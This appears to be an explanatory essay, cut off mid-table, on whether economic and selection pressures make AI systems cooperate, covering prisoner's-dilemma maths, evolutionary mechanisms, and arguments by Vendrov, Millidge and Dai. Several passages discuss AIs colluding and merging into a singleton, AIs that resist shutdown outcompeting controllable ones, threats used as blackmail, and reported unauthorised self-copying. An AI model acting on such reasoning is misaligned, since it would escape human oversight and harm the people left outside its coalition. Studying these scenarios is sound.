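# Whether cooperation among AI systems emerges by default from economic and survival pressures

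## What the question asks, and the theory of cooperation behind it

AI systems increasingly deal with one another as well as with people. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks over many steps on its own, may buy from, bargain with or work beside agents that other companies built. Writers on AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI from doing serious harm, disagree about whether such systems will cooperate without anyone making them. Some expect competition and cost to favor cooperative systems. Others expect the same pressures to favor selfish ones, or to produce AIs that work well together and leave people out.

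The dispute involves two questions, whether AI systems will cooperate with each other and whether they will cooperate with people. Answering one does not settle the other. To cooperate is to act so that others gain, at some sacrifice or risk to oneself, in a situation where everyone does better if everyone acts this way. To defect is to benefit from others' cooperation without contributing. A price-fixing cartel fits this definition of cooperation if "everyone" means only its members. Each member gives up the sales it could win by undercutting the others, and their customers pay higher prices as a result.

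"By default" means without anyone training, designing or regulating for cooperation. Cooperation doesn't count as default if it results from a developer training a model to keep its promises, or from a law making owners liable for what their agents do. A defender of the default claim has to show that selection pressure would be enough to produce cooperation. Selection pressure is anything that leads people or machines to copy, buy or keep some kinds of AI system more than others. The line between selection pressure and deliberate training is a little blurred, since a company may train its model to be honest only because honest models sell.

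The main alternative to relying on such pressure is alignment, which means that an AI system's aims fit what the people it serves or affects want. An aligned system would treat people well even without a reward for doing so. An unaligned system might still cooperate with people as long as it benefited, much as two firms can trade for decades without any goodwill between them.

### The prisoner's dilemma

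In a social dilemma, each party gains by defecting, but all lose if all defect. The smallest example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. With the usual payoffs, both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) adds a condition to the standard definition, that twice the reward for mutual cooperation must exceed the sum of the payoffs when only one player defects. Here 6 exceeds 5, so the players cannot beat steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

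In a single round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Defecting earns 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator, and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. Two players who both reason correctly therefore end up with 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Greater intelligence does not help them, and talking beforehand helps only if they can make binding promises.

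Repetition changes the sums. Let *w* be the chance, after each round, that the same two players will meet for another. Suppose both follow the harshest possible rule, which is to cooperate until the other player defects and then to defect for ever. A player who keeps cooperating expects

3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*).

A player who defects now collects 5 once and then 1 in every later round, for a total of

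5 + *w*/(1 − *w*).

Cooperating is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − *w*) leaves 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, or

*w* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is what a player gains by cheating once, and the denominator is the difference between the payoff from cheating and the payoff under punishment. When *w* is 0.9, a match lasts ten rounds on average, and a player earns 30 by cooperating steadily or 14 by cheating. When *w* is 0.2, cheating earns more, 5.25 compared with 3.75 for cooperating.

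Meeting this condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Two players who always defect also have reason to keep defecting, however long the game, because neither gains by being the only one to cooperate. The calculation assumes that the betrayed player survives to retaliate. This is plausible in a multipolar world, a future with many AI systems, none able to overpower all the rest. It fails for a singleton, a single agent or unified group that no one else can check. If a defector could disable its partner and keep collecting more than 3 a round, no value of *w* would make cooperation the better choice.

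### Five conditions under which selection favours cooperators

The players so far have made choices, but the evolutionary version of the problem doesn't require any, because the more successful types become more common. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, defines a cooperator as someone who bears a cost *c* so that another individual receives a benefit *b*. A defector bears no cost and provides no benefit. Both cost and benefit are measured in fitness, which means success at reproducing, whether through genes or imitation. For an AI system, the nearest equivalent of fitness would be the number of copies that people or other machines make and keep running.

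If cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player a benefit of 3, then under Nowak's payoffs two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 0, and when the types meet the defector gets 3 and the cooperator loses 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma again. In a population of 51 cooperators and 50 defectors, where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, the average cooperator earns 3 × 50/100 − 1 = 0.5, while the average defector earns 3 × 51/100 = 1.53. Defectors therefore multiply faster until no cooperators remain. Average fitness would be 2 if everyone cooperated, but selection reduces it to 0, the worst outcome for the population as a whole.

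Cooperation lasts only if some mechanism interrupts this process. *Human cooperation* (2013), a review that Nowak co-wrote, describes such a mechanism as an interaction structure, a pattern in how individuals meet, earn payoffs and compete to reproduce. Nowak's 2006 article identifies five mechanisms and gives a threshold for each.

| Mechanism | Why cooperators gain | Condition | With cost 1 and benefit 3 |
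|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | Help goes to others who carry the same trait | *r* > *c*/*b* | Relatedness above 1/3 |
| Direct reciprocity | The same two individuals meet again | *w* > *c*/*b* | Chance of another meeting above 1/3 |
| Indirect reciprocity | Help goes to those with a good reputation | *q* > *c*/*b* | Chance of knowing a reputation above 1/3 |
| Network reciprocity | Cooperators cluster among their neighbours | *b*/*c* > *k* | Fewer than 3 neighbours on average |
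| Group selection | Groups of cooperators grow and split faster | *b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m* | Maximum group size *n* below twice the number of groups *m* |

Kin selection favours helping a relative when the benefit multiplied by relatedness exceeds the cost, a condition called Hamilton's rule after the biologist W. D. Hamilton. Relatedness, *r*, is how much more likely than chance two agents are to share the trait in question. It is 1/2 for brothers and 1/8 for cousins, so at a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, selection favours helping a brother but not a cousin. As Nowak notes, the theory extends beyond families to any correlation between the traits of those who interact. It might therefore cover instances of one AI model, separate running copies that can share the same weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves). But because relatedness is measured against chance,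 if every agent in a market ran on identical weights, two that met would be no more likely to match than any other two, and selection would have no variants to act on.

Direct reciprocity is the repeated game described earlier, and its threshold is again (3 − 2)/(3 − 0) = 1/3. But meeting this threshold guarantees less than meeting the one for kin selection. When Hamilton's rule holds, cooperators out-reproduce defectors whether they are common or rare, and the same is true of the network and group conditions. Passing 1/3 here means only that an established population of reciprocators can keep defectors out. Nowak also gives a stricter test for whether a single reciprocator is more likely to take over a finite population of defectors than it would be by chance. With these numbers, that test requires *w* above 0.6. Between 1/3 and 0.6, cooperation can persist where it already exists, but selection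 does not help it get started, so what happens by default depends heavily on the starting point.

Direct reciprocity also requires that each side be able to help the other by more than it gives up. Indirect reciprocity relaxes this requirement because a third party can return the favour, but someone must observe the behaviour and pass the information on. Nowak does not count punishment as a sixth mechanism. Punishment can raise the level of cooperation, but the evolutionary models of it available in 2006 all relied on one of the five mechanisms to get started.

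### Axelrod's tournaments

Much of the optimism about reciprocity goes back to Robert Axelrod, who in the 1980s invited academics and hobbyists to submit computer programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The first tournament drew 14 entries and the second 63. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move, won both. Axelrod credited its success to never defecting first, retaliating, forgiving, not trying to outscore its partner, and being simple enough for others to understand.

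Later work has reproduced tit-for-tat's success but drawn a narrower lesson from it. Knight and colleagues restored the surviving Fortran code for the second tournament's entries and reran the contest 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs. A more elaborate variant by Otto Borufsen, which could escape mutual retaliation, won 31%, so the original tournament could have had a different winner by chance. The entries were also unusually cooperative, with an average cooperation rate of 75%. Entrants already knew that tit-for-tat had won the first tournament, and many had written programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it.

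Mistakes do more damage. When Knight and colleagues reversed 1% of moves at random, cooperation fell to 65% and tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten. They concede that the test is somewhat unfair to entrants who would have planned for errors had the rules included them. The weakness was already known. Nowak explains that one accidental defection between two tit-for-tat players sets off a long run of reprisals. A more generous version forgives a defection with probability 1 − *c*/*b*, or two times in three in the worked example. Another rule, win-stay, lose-shift, repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one. It maintains cooperation better once cooperation is common.

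Among 272 strategies, the best of the original entries ranked only sixteenth. Most of the leaders were programs that researchers tuned with training algorithms. These programs cooperated readily with one another and appeared to exploit weaker opponents. The revised advice that Knight and colleagues endorse begins with "Be a little envious." Which strategy does best evidently depends on which others are playing, and nobody yet knows which strategies future AI systems will encounter.

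### When natural selection applies to AI

The concept of fitness applies to software only if software can evolve. The usual test is a set of conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin published in 1970. *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, sets them out in full. Individuals must differ from one another, they must differ in how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents in the traits that cause those differences in survival and reproduction. None of these conditions is specific to genes, so Dan Hendrycks and others have been able to apply them to AI.

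AI systems vary in behaviour, both between rival companies' models and within a single model given different instructions. They inherit traits because developers build new versions from the weights, data or code of earlier ones, and firms imitate whatever works for their competitors. Their success differs because customers adopt some systems widely while developers retire others. But selection acts on a behaviour only if that behaviour affects the system's success. If a system spreads because its maker happened to win a large contract for reasons unrelated to the system's behaviour, selection is not acting on that behaviour.

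Boudry and Friederich add that a process can meet all three conditions and still be only marginally Darwinian. Biological lineages mostly change in small steps and stay separate, whereas AI developers borrow improvements across lineages and sometimes redesign a system from scratch. The more they do so, the less we can infer from biology about what to expect.

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a market that met the conditions. Twenty agents answered arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. All ran on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their standing instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with one whose instructions were a reworded copy of a profitable survivor's. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In a market that charged for every token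 (fragment of text) an agent produced, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. No rule penalised accuracy in that market, but instructions to answer without showing any working kept costs low, and they spread.

No agent knew the payment rules or received any feedback, so strategy cannot explain the change. A bias in the rewording cannot explain it either, because accuracy drifted upwards, if anything, in a control group where the experimenters removed agents at random. The experiment shows that a market can select for a trait that nobody put a price on, but it does not test cooperation, because the agents never traded or communicated.

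### Selection by people and selection no one steers

Lewontin's conditions don specify who or what does the selecting, so sheepdogs satisfy them as well as wolves do. Boudry and Friederich think the important question is who controls reproduction. When people decide which animals breed, the population is domesticated and its traits depend on what the breeders want, which has produced both docile dogs and fighting dogs. When animals escape that control, they go feral and blind selection resumes. By this standard AI is still domesticated, since people decide which systems to build and release. Boudry and Friederich note that this does not make AI safe, giving the example of a weapon that an army selects for lethality.

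Darwin recognised an intermediate case between deliberate breeding and natural selection, "unconscious selection", in which people favour certain animals without planning to alter the breed. Much of the AI market may work this way, since buyers choose on price and convenience and get other traits along with the purchase. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, goes further and sets aside the distinction between deliberate and natural selection, arguing that developers in practice select the traits competition pushes them towards rather than those people would ideally choose. Boudry and Friederich reply that the distinction determines whether the surviving systems turn out selfish.

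The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, which people control, from "ecosystem" scenarios, which they do not. Boudry thinks the three overstate how close AI is to the ecosystem kind. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that AI systems have already copied themselves without authorisation in experiments, and that even a careful breeder judges systems by their behaviour and can miss rare, catastrophic failures. According to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they worry more broadly that imperfect control selects most strongly for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Both sides accept that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but disagree about how near it is. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable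 AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators have no agreed measure of when a deployment has become evolvable enough to need controls.

AI systems might also do the steering themselves. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three mathematical models of a population adjusting to a changed environment. Under selection alone, adjustment can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour starts out rare. It is faster when individuals pass on what they have learned, provided they learn well enough, and faster still when agents generate variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. But when agents judge their variants against a mistaken target, searching harder leads them to the wrong behaviour sooner, even as their measured performance improves. Selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the population in this model, but the correction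 may be slow.

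## The argument that competition makes AIs cooperate

Much AI safety research assumes that competition will reward AI systems that plan well and seek power. The usual argument, called instrumental convergence, is that money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so capable agents will pursue them whatever they ultimately want. The AI researcher Ivan Vendrov thinks it is at least as plausible that competition rewards cooperation. He offers this as speculation meant to provoke thought, and most of his evidence comes from biology.

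### The evidence from biomass

Vendrov treats evolution as a contest for power that has run for billions of years, and he measures power by biomass, the amount of living matter an organism controls. Bacteria, plants and fungi hold more than 99% of it, and none of them does much planning. He sets them aside because plants and fungi move their matter slowly and bacteria are too small and simple to compare with animals. Among animals, humans and eusocial insects stand out. By his estimate, humans make up about half of all large-animal biomass, and livestock most of the rest. Eusocial insects such as ants and termites, which live in colonies where most members work instead of breeding, are 2% of insect species but most of insect biomass. An ant cannot plan and learns very little, but Vendrov argues that ants share with people the ability to coordinate with thousands or millions of their own species.

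The first figure is about right. *The Woody Planet*, an article on trees and shrubs, puts all life at about 550 billion tonnes of carbon and all animals, including humans, at about 2 billion, or less than 0.37%. Everything else therefore makes up more than 99.6%, although that includes some microbes other than bacteria. But this shows only that organisms can do without planning, not that they need cooperation, since a tree gets its mass from sunlight, air and water.

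The insect figure probably holds as well. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the arthropods in soil (insects, mites, spiders and their relatives) have a dry mass of about 200 million tonnes. Ants and termites make up about 55% of this (110 million tonnes), and all insects together about two-thirds (133 million). The central estimate for arthropods above ground is 50 million tonnes. Even if all of those were insects and none were ants or termites, ants and termites would still make up 110/183, or 60%, of insect biomass. However, the above-ground data are poor, and under the same assumptions the upper estimate of 200 million tonnes would lower that share to 33%.

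Vendrov's figure for humans looks too high, at least among mammals. Our World in Data, a research publisher, puts humans at 36% of mammal biomass, livestock and pets at 59% and wild mammals at 5%. Cattle alone make up 38%, yet they are not more powerful than humans. Vendrov counts livestock as matter under human control, which is fair, but it means that biomass by itself is a poor measure of power. An AI system could likewise spread to every office in the world because people found it useful, without controlling anything.

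Humans' lead over wild mammals in biomass is also recent. According to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s. People and their domesticated mammals together weighed roughly the same then, and weigh about 1,100 million tonnes now. Large cooperative societies existed for thousands of years before that growth, so cooperation cannot be the whole explanation. Fayle and Klimes (2022), in *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance*, credit ants' success to eusociality and partnerships with other species, but also to bodies and diets that evolve easily. Members of an ant colony are usually close relatives, so kin selection could explain much of their cooperation. Among AIs, kin selection would apply only to copies or near-copies.

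Vendrov also cited trends in AI as evidence. When he wrote, the most promising systems were language models, which learn from human writing, while reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) had lost ground. He acknowledged that this might be temporary, and it proved to be, since developers now combine the two methods and sell language models as agents.

### Whether cooperators can also seek power

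Vendrov expects future AI systems to have plenty of both cooperation and agency, but he claims that cooperation and power-seeking exclude each other. A cooperator looks for dealings that benefit both sides, while a power-seeker tries to win zero-sum conflicts. If selection favors cooperators over power-seekers, the usual prediction that capable AIs will seek power may be wrong.

This seems the weakest step in his argument. A struggle for power can destroy wealth while it lasts and still end in an order that produces a great deal. A dictatorship may even be more productive than a democracy in the short run. Vendrov himself later cites the Persian and Roman empires as coalition builders, because they tolerated local religions and customs and often gave communities more security than independence would have. But that tolerance was for communities that surrendered. The empires both sought power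 and cooperated, and each activity helped the other. If that is common, we can't infer from the success of cooperators that power-seekers lose.

Cooperation also has to mean more than compliance, because a compliant tool such as a hammer can be used for whatever its owner wants, including an attack on someone else. Vendrov accepts that selection favours cooperation only where cooperators can punish defectors. He adds that there must be other powerful parties to deal with, preferably ones that are easy to hurt and hard to destroy. In his view, it also helps if the parties have overlapping values, communicate a lot, and can make binding commitments, for instance through a legal system or by showing their code.

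Vendrov admits that the biological record might have other explanations. Evolution may have got stuck before it reached powerful planners, just as it never produced the bicycle, even though bicycles are efficient. Human designers could build the planners it missed. Or planning may have been a poor use of energy for brains because of limits on data and communication that computers may not share. He therefore recommends strengthening the circumstances that favour cooperation. That may be good advice, but if cooperation depends on people following it, cooperation does not arise by default.

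### Why harsh competition need not leave one winner

The AI researcher Beren Millidge gives a fuller version of the argument in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, a December 2025 talk about a multipolar world with perhaps trillions of AIs. He argues against a worry he takes from the blogger Scott Alexander. The worry is that under Malthusian competition, in which a population grows until it can barely support itself, anyone who spends resources on something other than growth loses to someone who doesn't. AIs can copy themselves quickly, so they might reach that state soon, and competition would then eliminate whatever values their makers had given them.

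Millidge replies that much of nature already lives like this and is full of variety. Plankton compete for the same sunlight in an ocean that is similar throughout, yet no single best plankton has replaced all the others. One reason is that each further improvement in an ability tends to bring less benefit than the last. Another is that organisms have limited energy, and energy used for speed can't be used for armour, so species specialise. New species also create openings for others, such as those that feed on them.

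His remaining reason is frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's success depends on how common it is. As a species spreads, other species gain more by specialising against it. Suppose rivals learn to exploit the habits of one type of trading agent as it becomes familiar, so that it earns 3 − 2*p*, where *p* is its share of the market, while every other agent earns 2. The type spreads until it has half the market, where 3 − 2*p* equals 2, and shrinks if its share is above half.

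None of this favours cooperation by itself, because a varied ecosystem contains plenty of parasites. Millidge's argument for cooperation relies on the strength of groups. If everyone fights alone, the first few who band together can overpower the rest, so even a wholly selfish agent has reason to join. *AGIs as collectives* describes human history in similar terms. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) Humans took over the world from the chimpanzees because millions of them built up a shared culture, which made them capable of something no single human was clever enough to do.

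A group lasts only if it can deal with members who take without giving, and Millidge thinks competition also produces ways to do this. He explains affection as a support for reciprocity, anger as a way of punishing cheats, and envy as a check on anyone who becomes too powerful. Ideas such as duty, justice and liberalism then extend cooperation to much larger societies. He expects AI societies to develop something similar, and adds that language models already understand these ideas well from human writing. That understanding may matter in practice, but it comes from training data, not competition.

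The argument from groups works best when there are many small groups. With the earlier cost of 1 and benefit of 3, Nowak's condition for group selection would let ten competing groups sustain cooperation with up to 19 members each, and five groups with up to 9. Five companies running thousands of agents each would far exceed that limit, and free-riders would spread inside each fleet faster than cooperative fleets could displace the others. Something else would have to keep the agents cooperating, such as shared weights or an owner who removes free-riders.

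Several commenters on Millidge's talk also doubt that the resulting values would be recognisable. One considers human drives largely arbitrary, since evolution could have found many ways to get humans to raise more humans. This objection is persuasive about details such as anger. Any society whose members deal with each other repeatedly needs some way to deter cheating, but it could do so without anger. Someone who appears to be Millidge concedes in a reply that competition *can* produce goodness but doesn't always, and that widespread cooperation might not include people or match what they think of as good.

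### The conditions for cooperative values

Millidge names six conditions under which cooperative values evolve. One is that agents have roughly equal power, because otherwise the strongest can ignore the others. He notes that an agent can be stronger than any other and still be much weaker than all the others combined. A system with 30% of the world's computing power could still lose to a coalition with the other 70%, provided the coalition held together. Whether AIs meet this condition depends on how far the leading system pulls ahead, which nobody can predict with much confidence.

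Interactions must also be positive-sum, meaning that both sides can gain. AIs that do varied work for many customers would have plenty to trade. Millidge is less sure about AIs with a single goal, because one that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staplers have less to offer each other than two people with many wants. Yet even they would gain by not fighting over metal. Interactions are probably positive-sum unless one AI's goal is directly opposed to another's.

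The third condition is a way to prevent defection and deception. People judge whether to trust each other mainly by words, faces and past conduct. An AI might inspect another's code, or the internal states that produce its behaviour, and Millidge thinks this could make deception almost impossible. That seems optimistic, because an AI can choose which code to show, and one that always shows everything is easy to exploit. A program that can copy itself anywhere may also be able to break an agreement and disappear more easily than a person with a body and an address. AIs might come to meet this condition, but they don't clearly meet it now.

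Memory and reputation turn single encounters into a repeated game. AIs have an advantage here because they could keep exact records indefinitely, while people forget who behaved badly sixty years ago. An AI that expects to last for centuries also has more future dealings to lose, so *w*, the chance of another meeting, is closer to 1. But a system that can start again under a new name can escape a bad reputation. Millidge also calls forgiving tit-for-tat the optimal strategy for repeated play, but Knight and colleagues' reruns of Axelrod's tournament don't support a claim that strong.

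Of these conditions, AIs seem most likely to meet the one on communication. People have to put their thoughts into words, but one copy of a model could send its internal representations directly to another. Different models would need some kind of translation. In *Intelligence is in the Interaction* (2026), the MIT doctoral student Ayush Chopra argues that smart agents have the same coordination failures as humans, and that better interaction fixes these failures but better reasoning does not. If so, communication may matter more than intelligence.

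The last condition is a limit on computation, and very capable AIs seem least likely to meet it. People follow rules such as "do not steal" partly because they cannot work out, case by case, when stealing would benefit them. An AI that could work this out would not need the rule. In the earlier repeated game, cooperation was the better choice only if *w* was at least 0.5. An agent that follows a rule of cooperating will cooperate at any value of *w*. A calculating agent will cooperate when *w* is 0.9 but defect if it falls to 0.4, perhaps because its partner is about to be shut down. Millidge accepts that such AIs might have something like a civilisation without having values. They would keep calculating the best time to defect, although they might never find one.

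According to one commenter on the talk, an AI wouldn't need great intelligence to abandon cooperation that was no longer useful. People drop habits as soon as they stop being useful, as when someone who has used one kind of calendar for five years hears of a better one and switches. Cooperation that rests on its usefulness would be equally easy to drop, whereas someone who cares about a friend for the friend's own sake will usually go on caring even if the friendship becomes less useful. If that is correct, competition could produce AIs that cooperate very reliably while cooperation is useful to them, with no assurance that they would continue afterwards.

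### What cheap coordination would change

Millidge thinks that if AIs cooperate more easily than people, they could form much larger units than any human organisation. Conquered land supplies troops for further conquest, but he argues that no ancient empire went on to rule the world because coordination was too difficult. A pharaoh had to send a general, who might want the throne, and bureaucrats, who might keep the taxes. An AI could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it.

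The computer engineer Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, had made a related point much earlier by comparing AIs with companies. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade, which means bargaining, enforcing contracts and missing some deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. Or they can merge, which avoids some of those costs but leaves the owners with managers and employees who have interests of their own. Two AIs could merge without that lasting drawback. They would build a third AI that maximises

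*U* = *λU*₁ + (1 − *λ*)*U*₂,

where *U*₁ and *U*₂ are their utility functions, which score outcomes by how much each AI wants them, and *λ* is a weight between 0 and 1 that they agree on. Then they would hand over all their information and assets. Each would have to check the new AI only once, while they were building it. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

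AIs that cannot merge might rewrite their goals to match, but Dai thought they might need a trusted third party to verify the change, so the process could stop at two blocs with no third party left. Two months later, in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), Dai added that two AIs that are rational by the standards of ordinary decision theory might refuse to merge into another rational AI but agree to merge into an irrational one. Today's language models also have no explicit utility function to average. They might still negotiate over the design of a successor, but that would be much messier than averaging two utility functions.

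In the later essay *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai treats the ability to coordinate as part of what makes an AI competitive, because factions that can merge would outcompete those that cannot. An AI that lets people shut it down or alter it could hardly merge with one that doesn't, so it would miss out on the gains from merging. Selection for cooperation among AIs could therefore work against the AIs that people are best able to control.

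*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019) reaches a similar result without utility functions. Companies tend to stop growing at a certain size because coordination costs rise faster than the number of people. Ten employees form 45 pairs that may need to coordinate, and a hundred form 4,950. If every worker were an AI with the same aims as the chief executive, nearly all the costs of conflicting aims would disappear, and the company could keep growing. A country that put its whole economy under copies of one AI might then outcompete countries that did not. This weakens Millidge's argument from diminishing returns, because the costs that now keep organisations small may be among the first that AI removes.

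However, Dai's argument covers only agents with shared aims. Two firms that each want to maximise their own profit have *similar* aims, which make them rivals. A firm that gave its best methods to competitors would lose to one that sold them. Copies of an AI that all serve one owner would share aims, but AIs that serve competing owners would not, unless they put some common purpose above their owners' interests.

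### Why capable AIs might still fight

*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) examines the assumption that AIs clever enough to run an economy would avoid wasteful conflict, and lists ways it could fail. Fighting might not be wasteful by the AIs' own standards. Or it might be wasteful, but the AIs might be able to fight without being able to avoid fighting.

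Private information is a familiar cause of conflict. Suppose two AIs dispute resources worth 100, and a fight would cost each of them 10. The first believes it has a 70% chance of winning, so it will not settle for less than 60. The second believes it has a 60% chance, so it wants at least 50. No division of the 100 can satisfy both. If they both knew that the true odds were 70 to 30, the second would accept as little as 20, and any settlement that gave the first between 60 and 80 would leave both better off than fighting. Disclosure would solve the problem only if each side could prove that its information was accurate and reveal its strengths without also revealing its weaknesses.

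Two parties that agree on the odds of a war may still fight it if they cannot bind themselves to a peaceful settlement. The discussion under *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* gives an example in which country A would conquer country B with a probability of 0.9, and the war would cost each side $1 trillion. Both would gain by rolling a ten-sided die instead, with A winning on nine of the ten numbers. But if A lost the roll, it could invade anyway. B would then stay independent only by winning both the roll and the war, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, so B has no reason to accept the die.

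AIs may be better than countries at making credible promises. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that an AGI might change its own goals, and let others partly observe them, to make its promises credible. But this would also make its threats credible, and they expect AGIs to use it for blackmail as well as bargaining.

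Clifton and colleagues argue that credible commitment and disclosure would not remove every cause of conflict. Two AIs could each commit to demanding 60 out of 100 before learning that the other had done the same. Some AIs might also have preferences that favour conflict, such as spite or a taste for risk, and training could instil these by accident. For instance, a training contest that scored agents only by rank would reward them as much for harming a rival as for doing better themselves.

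Clifton and colleagues also point out that in the early stages of a multipolar world, strategic pressure might make it risky for an AI to adopt tools that would help it cooperate. For example, an AI that opened its code to inspection before its rivals did might lose to them. Competition would then delay cooperation, and the delay could matter a great deal if the conflicts in the meantime were large enough.

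### From cooperation to a singleton

Millidge sees another danger if AIs overcome these obstacles. AIs that can share thoughts and goals might combine into "super-minds", which he compares to single cells first joining into animals. At some point, joining the largest super-mind might benefit an AI more than staying independent, and everything could then converge on a singleton. He thinks the chance of this grows over time, because a world that becomes a singleton is unlikely to stop being one. A singleton would also end the rough equality of power that his first condition requires.

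Millidge hopes that a singleton built this way would have better values than one that a single laboratory got wrong, because AIs would join only if they found its values acceptable. A commenter replies that an AI with 1% of the bargaining power might join in exchange for a 1% weight in the shared goal, without having to like the other 99%.

Physics and disloyalty may limit this cooperation. A mind that surrounded a star would be several light-minutes across, so a single thought might take it minutes. To settle another star, it would have to send out a successor that it could not supervise and that might drift towards its own goals. Even nearby parts might start to reproduce for their own benefit, a failure that Millidge compares to cancer. He also considers a looser arrangement possible, like that of a slime mould, whose cells come together to reproduce and then separate. He tentatively advises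 people who have to live alongside many AIs to make as many of them aligned as possible, which implies that competition alone may not be enough.

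## The argument from the cost of training and hardware

Millidge and Vendrov start from separate agents that gain by cooperating, while this argument starts from the cost of building and running AI. Training a leading model is so expensive that few companies can do it, and chips are most cost-effective when many users share one model. Most AI agents would then be copies of a handful of models, and copies might cooperate as close relatives do. The full argument is a reconstruction from separate sources. Researchers who study the costs of AI make the points about training and chips, usually while discussing something else, and the step from copies to cooperation comes mainly from online debates about AI safety.

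### What a frontier model costs

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks spending and computing power in AI, estimates that it cost xAI about $490 million to train Grok 4, a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). The training used an estimated 246 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips. These figures are uncertain because they rely on vague public statements from xAI. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive training run by then cost about ten times as much as GPT-4's. An earlier Epoch AI analysis projected that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, which only the best-funded organisations could afford.

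The final training run is also a small part of the cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about 10% of that went to the final training runs of models the company released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research.

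Once a company has a model, another copy costs almost nothing beyond the hardware that runs it. If *N* instances share a training bill *F* and each costs *c* to run, the average cost of an instance is

*F*/*N* + *c*.

With a bill of $490 million, the first term is $490,000 per instance for a thousand instances, $490 for a million and $4.90 for 100 million. Instance counts that large may be reached soon. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) concludes from expected shipments of memory for AI chips between 2025 and 2027 that this hardware could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents at once on today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion on a cheaper one. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the range for frontier models at 33 to 171 million.

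But a market that large also lets more companies pay for training. Suppose a hundred models divided 171 million agents equally. Each model would have 1.71 million instances, and a training bill like Grok 4's would come to about $290 per instance. Li and Bye's revenue estimates imply that, at current prices, customers would pay at least $75,000 a year for an agent that ran continuously. Even if research made the true bill ten times larger, it would be less than 4% of a year's revenue from each instance. The real share would probably be higher, because developers replace their models often and, as Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief*, the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than that of any earlier transformative technology. Still, the cost of training limits the number of models much less in a large market than in a small one.

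Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, give another reason for doubt. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several, often because starting up is expensive and each further sale costs little. They accept that AI has such costs and that only three or perhaps four companies compete at the frontier. Yet developers such as DeepSeek and Meta keep releasing models that would have been at the frontier six months earlier, trained for a fraction of the price. Goldstein and Salib expect this to last, because each further gain in ability takes a much larger increase in computing, while better methods keep making existing abilities cheaper to reproduce.

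Followers may also save on research, since they can see which ideas worked. If so, final training runs should take a larger share of their computing budgets. Denain and Wu find a share of 23% at the Chinese company MiniMax, which fits this prediction, but only 12%, close to OpenAI's share, at Z.ai, another Chinese company. Three companies are too few to show whether followers save on research.

### Why chips favour popular models

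To produce one token, a chip has to move a model's weights from its memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. With a single request, moving the weights takes much longer than the arithmetic, so most of the chip sits idle. Operators therefore batch requests, so that the chip reads the weights once to produce the next token for every request in the batch. Partly for this reason, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by their memory and the links between them as well as by the speed of their arithmetic.

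To illustrate the saving with invented numbers, suppose a chip costs $3.60 an hour, takes 20 milliseconds to read the weights, and needs another 0.1 milliseconds for each request in the batch.

| Requests in the batch | Time for each token | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.1 ms | 50 | $20.10 |
| 10 | 21 ms | 48 | $2.10 |
| 100 | 30 ms | 33 | $0.30 |
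| 1,000 | 120 ms | 8 | $0.12 |

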